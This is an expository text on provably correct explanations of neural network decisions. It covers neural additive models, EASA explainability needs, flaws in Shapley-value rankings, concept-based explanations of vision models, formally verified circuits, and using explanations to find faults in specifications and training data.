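Choosing a different kind of network before training can make explanations much cheaper. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For a yes-or-no decision, the answer is yes if the sum is at least 0. Each feature contributes separately, so the sorting method for linear models works here too. But each fᵢ is a network, so a verifier is needed to find how far its output can fall.

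*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. First, a verifier narrows the range of each feature's drop until the ranges no longer overlap, which is enough to rank the features. Each query involves a network with only one input, and the queries can run in parallel. The method then uses a binary search to find how many of the features with the smallest drops it can free, which gives a smallest explanation. For 1,000 features, this search needs about 10 queries on the whole model.

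As printed, the binary search returns the features with the smallest drops, which are at the wrong end of the ranking. A slower version in the same paper correctly removes those features first.

The researchers compared the method with the deletion algorithm, which tried the least sensitive features first.

| Data | Features in the explanation, new method | Time, new method | Features in the explanation, deletion | Time, deletion |
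| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The new method was slower on the loan data, but its explanations were much smaller. Replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to 5 seconds on the credit data and 7 seconds on the loan data. But only 31% of those explanations were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the loan data, because the samples can miss a narrow dip in one of the small networks.

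In a monotone network, raising an input never lowers the output, so the worst case is when all the free features take their lowest values. Running the network once on that input shows whether a high output is guaranteed, which means the deletion algorithm needs no verifier. Bassan and colleagues note that finding a smallest explanation is still difficult for these networks.

Additive models give up interactions between features. For any additive model with two inputs,

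f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. The two-input network from the first section, which outputs the distance between x₁ and x₂, gives 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so no additive model can represent it. For a table of loan applications, the loss may be small. In an image, the meaning of a pixel depends almost entirely on the pixels around it, so an additive model of the pixels would be a poor way to find a runway.

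## What proved explanations are worth to engineers and users

An explanation can come with a proof and still be no use to the person who receives it. Suppose a mechanic is given a proof that the values of 12 of a network's 400 inputs guarantee its advice to replace a bearing. The mechanic has to decide whether the advice is right, and the proof doesn't show that.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

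In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA separates the people who develop, approve or investigate a system from those who use its output at work. The table compares each group's needs with what a proved explanation can offer.

| Reader | What they need to find out | What a proved explanation can offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | How inputs affect outputs, where the model performs badly, and whether the data or the model is biased | The inputs that settle an output, and the changes that would alter it |
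| Certification authorities | Whether the model has unintended behaviour | The same, as a claim they can check again |
| Accident investigators | What the system did before the accident, and why | An explanation of any recorded output, calculated afterwards |
| Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff | Whether to act on the output in front of them | A short list of decisive readings, if it arrives in time |

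Investigators can wait for an explanation. EASA wants applicants to record the sequence of inputs and outputs, so an investigator could explain a network's output for a recorded image even if computing the explanation took seven hours, as it did for one network in the previous section. A pilot in a time-critical situation, however, needs a concise explanation, or none until the situation is over.

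EASA wants explanations for people who use the output to be clear, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. An explanation is relevant if its reader can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA lists no means of compliance for validity. A proof that the named inputs guarantee the output would support a claim of validity, but it wouldn't make the explanation relevant.

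For engineers, EASA mentions methods such as saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and pictures of a network's filters. These methods normally come without proofs, and EASA calls the list illustrative. The objectives may also change, since they come from the second issue of the concept paper and EASA (2026) reports publishing a proposed third issue on 3 June.

### How Shapley values can mislead

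Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of a guarantee. Some of the best known estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

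where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The same number comes from fixing the features one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the average output changes when i's turn comes, and averaging those changes.

Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. The misranking can occur even in a function with two inputs.

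| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees this output and fixing x₂ does not, so {x₁} is the only abductive explanation and x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5 when nothing is fixed, 1 when x₁ is fixed and 0.5 when x₂ is fixed. The two possible orders of fixing x₁ and x₂ change the average as follows.

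| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, then x₂ | −0.5 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | +0.5 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 0 | −0.5 |

The ranking gives the entire score to x₂, which is irrelevant, and 0 to the feature that determines the output. An engineer who followed this ranking would investigate x₂, although changing x₂ alone has no effect on this output.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores explain why this output is below average. They always add up to the difference between the output and the average, here 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Learning that x₂ = 1 rules out the output of 4, which is a good reason to expect a lower number. The arithmetic is correct, but it is a mistake to read the scores as a list of the features that determined the output.

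The scores also depend on which inputs count towards the average. If (0, 0) never occurs in practice and the other three inputs are equally common, x₁ scores about 0.42 and x₂ about −0.08, which reverses the ranking.

A different choice of v removes the problem. Let v(S) be 1 if S is sufficient to guarantee the output and 0 if it isn't. A feature then has a positive score exactly when it is relevant:

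- If adding i makes S sufficient, then S ∪ {i} contains an abductive explanation. That explanation must include i, because S was not sufficient without it, so i is relevant.
- If i belongs to an abductive explanation A, adding i to the rest of A makes it sufficient. This counts towards i's score, and nothing can cancel it, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

With this v, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the previous section's bearing rule, which requires high vibration and either high temperature or metal in the oil, vibration scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each. However, calculating the scores exactly may take up to 2ⁿ sufficiency checks, whereas the deletion algorithm finds one explanation in n checks.

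Huang and Marques-Silva's argument therefore challenges a common interpretation of the usual Shapley scores, but not Shapley's formula. An engineer who wants to know which sensor readings determined the advice needs a test of which readings are sufficient to produce it. The usual scores may be more useful for explaining why one bearing's estimate is below the fleet average.

Graphs can mislead in a similar way. People usually interpret a neural additive model, which adds up one small network per feature, by graphing each network's output. In a home-equity loan example from Bassan and colleagues, a user might conclude from the graphs that one feature alone guarantees a positive answer, though small changes in either of two other features can reverse it.

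### Objections to proved explanations

Proved explanations can be too large to help. For one network in the previous section, they contained 72% of a photograph on average, which does little to show what mattered. Size is a serious problem for images but much less so for tabular data, where explanations of credit decisions contained about four features.

A single prediction can also have a huge number of abductive explanations. Suppose a system raises an alarm when at least 10 of 20 warning signs are present, and all 20 are present. Any ten signs guarantee the alarm, so there are 184,756 abductive explanations. Someone who saw only one might think the other ten signs didn't matter. The sufficiency-based score avoids this by giving each sign 1/20.

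A remedy that takes less computation is to report the features that belong to every abductive explanation. These are exactly the features that can each change the output on their own, so a verifier can find them all with n queries, one per feature. The alarm has no such feature, so the user learns that no single sign was decisive.

Another objection is that the free features can take combinations of values that never occur. In the bearing rule, suppose metal appears in the oil only when vibration is high. Metal in the oil then guarantees the advice by itself, but the standard definition also considers metal with low vibration and so requires a second feature. Engineers can fix this by restricting the definition to possible inputs:

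f(x) = f(v) for every x in C with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S,

where C is the set of inputs that can occur. The guarantee then depends on C. If metal from another component gets into the oil while vibration is low, the one-feature explanation is wrong. For photographs, nobody knows how to write C.

Limiting the free features to small changes avoids many impossible inputs but weakens the guarantee. When the features are measurements, engineers can choose limits with a practical meaning, such as the accuracy of each sensor, whereas a limit of two grey levels on every pixel has none. With sensor accuracies as the limits, the explanation identifies readings that guarantee the advice even if every other sensor is off by its full tolerance. A mechanic can use it to decide which readings to take again.

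### Whether an explanation improves decisions

Proved explanations exist for wrong outputs as well as right ones. If a network mistakes a shadow for a crack, some set of pixels guarantees that mistake, and a verifier may be able to prove that it does. The proof shows only that the explanation is true of the network. To detect the error, the user must be able to compare the explanation with something they know about cracks, shadows or the aircraft.

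This comparison is easier when the inputs are named measurements than when they are pixels. If the explanation is "vibration and metal in the oil", a mechanic can inspect the oil. But a minimal set of inputs provides little of the other information that EASA suggests including in an explanation, such as the goal of an action, the source of the data and the trade-offs behind a decision.

More detail doesn't always make an explanation better, because it takes more mental effort to absorb. EASA describes this trade-off as depending on the user's expertise, the urgency and how far the user trusts the system. A good explanation should make people reject more of the system's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. Raising trust is the wrong target for a safety engineer, because people can trust a system too much. EASA lists both over-trust and under-trust among the difficulties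 that AI creates.

An experiment can measure both rates. If mechanics accept 30% of wrong advice without explanations and 20% with them, researchers need about 290 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To measure what the proof adds, they would also need a group that receives unproved explanations in the same format. The proof can improve decisions in that comparison only where the proved and unproved explanations differ.

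### Explanations made of concepts

Explanations are easier to judge when they use concepts such as "harbour" rather than sets of pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines abductive and contrastive explanations in terms of such concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the model's answer no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer.

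Like Mangal and colleagues' work on requirements written in words, the method maps the network's internal vector for an image into CLIP's space, where each concept has its own vector. It then erases selected concepts from the image's vector, maps the result back and runs the rest of the network to see whether the answer changes.

Erasure is difficult because concepts overlap. In two dimensions, let "boat" be (1, 0), "sea" be (0.6, 0.8) and the image's vector be (1, 0.5). The image's score for each concept, the dot product of their vectors, is 1. Subtracting the "sea" component gives (0.4, −0.3), which also reduces the "boat" score to 0.4. Canizales and colleagues propose finding the vector nearest the original that has a "sea" score of 0 and an unchanged "boat" score, which here is (1, −0.75). But there may be no photograph that produces that vector. They also tested two existing erasure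 methods.

If one of 150 concepts is fixed, checking sufficiency directly from its definition means testing 2¹⁴⁹ combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original answer. They prove that erasing all the other concepts at once is then enough to test whether a set of concepts is sufficient.

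The assumption has experimental support but no proof. If a network answers "ship" when only "boat" remains, but "truck" when "boat" and "countryside" remain, the quick test would accept {boat} as sufficient, although {boat} doesn't meet the definition. Contrastive explanations are less vulnerable because the test did change the answer, though a smaller set might also have changed it.

The experiments covered CLIP itself and the image classifiers ResNet18 and VGG19, using photographs of animals and objects as well as satellite images. Proved pixel explanations are usually for much smaller networks. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one search found an average of over 10,000 abductive explanations per image.

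Canizales and colleagues looked for explanations that many images share. In each of the four cases they report in detail, at least one erasure method needed at most five explanations to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones. In most cases, the most frequent explanations remained stable when the team split the images into two groups.

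The coverage figures include only images for which the network's answer stayed the same when the procedure ran without erasing any concept. One erasure method often changed VGG19's answer even without erasing anything, so the team dropped that method for VGG19.

Some explanations are strange. The concept "fairy" alone was enough for CLIP to classify a satellite image as annual crops, and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues used another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each case. Explanations with mostly relevant concepts were more common than those with mostly irrelevant concepts, but many were mixed. VGG19 had the most irrelevant concepts, which they suggest may be due to the mapping into CLIP's space and not to how VGG19 makes decisions.

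The theorem is therefore about combinations of erasures applied to one image's vector. It doesn't prove that the vocabulary contains the concepts the network uses, that CLIP's "harbour" matches what people mean by the word, or that erasing a vector is like removing a harbour from the scene.

### Proofs about circuits inside a network

Other researchers explain a network through its parts. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons or connections that reproduces its behaviour on some set of inputs. Researchers usually find circuits by disabling components and testing the rest on sample inputs, so a circuit can fail on an input they didn't try. A proved circuit g must instead satisfy

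|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a stated region X.

In the two-input network from the first section, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), for example, the second ReLU is always 0 when x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4, so the first ReLU alone is a circuit with ε = 0 on this region. Outside this region the circuit can fail completely. At (0, 1), the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

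*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees of this kind. It also covers "patching", in which researchers set a disabled component's output to a value other than 0. In the example, replacing the second ReLU's output with any value up to 0.1 changes y by at most 0.1, so a proof can cover the whole range of replacements.

Finding a minimal circuit is harder than finding a minimal set of input features. Suppose two neurons always contribute +3 and −3 to the output. Disabling both changes nothing, but disabling either one changes the output by 3. An algorithm that removes one neuron at a time would keep both, even though a smaller circuit exists.

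Proving that a circuit matches the network doesn't require a list of concepts, but it also doesn't show what the circuit represents. Canizales and colleagues make this criticism of circuit methods in general, whose explanations consist of neurons and other internal parts. Calling a circuit a "wheel detector" is a separate claim that the proof doesn't support.

### Finding faults in specifications and data

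Unlike users, engineers can investigate a surprising explanation before anyone relies on the system. This is partly why Cima and colleagues studied whether explanation methods could fill gaps in learning assurance.

An explanation can reveal a fault in a specification that the network meets. For example, the earlier 50-hour limit on a bearing's estimated life was proved for a set X of readings that indicate heavy wear. Suppose that for one of these readings, the abductive explanation is "temperature", so this temperature guarantees a low estimate whatever the vibration. The engineers check X and find only hot bearings, because every worn bearing on the test rig ran hot. The specification therefore never required a low estimate for a worn bearing that stays cool. If temperature is also a contrastive explanation on its own, the engineers can use the verifier's counterexample as a test case.

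Concept explanations can point to faults in the data. In one example from Canizales and colleagues, the concept "harbour" was enough for the network to answer "ship". The network may have learned to recognise the surroundings because most of its training images of ships showed harbours. Engineers can test this with photographs of harbours without ships. If the network classifies these as ships, engineers can add such photographs to the training data.

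Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a similar fault, in which a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose triangular rotor pylon resembles a cone. The example illustrates explanation methods in general, as the article doesn't mention a proof.

A proved explanation could make the suspicion precise by showing that the triangular pixels alone guarantee the answer "helicopter". The verifier would have to let most of the image vary freely, which is very hard for a full-sized detector. Photographing more cones and adding helicopters with differently shaped pylons to the training set would be quicker.
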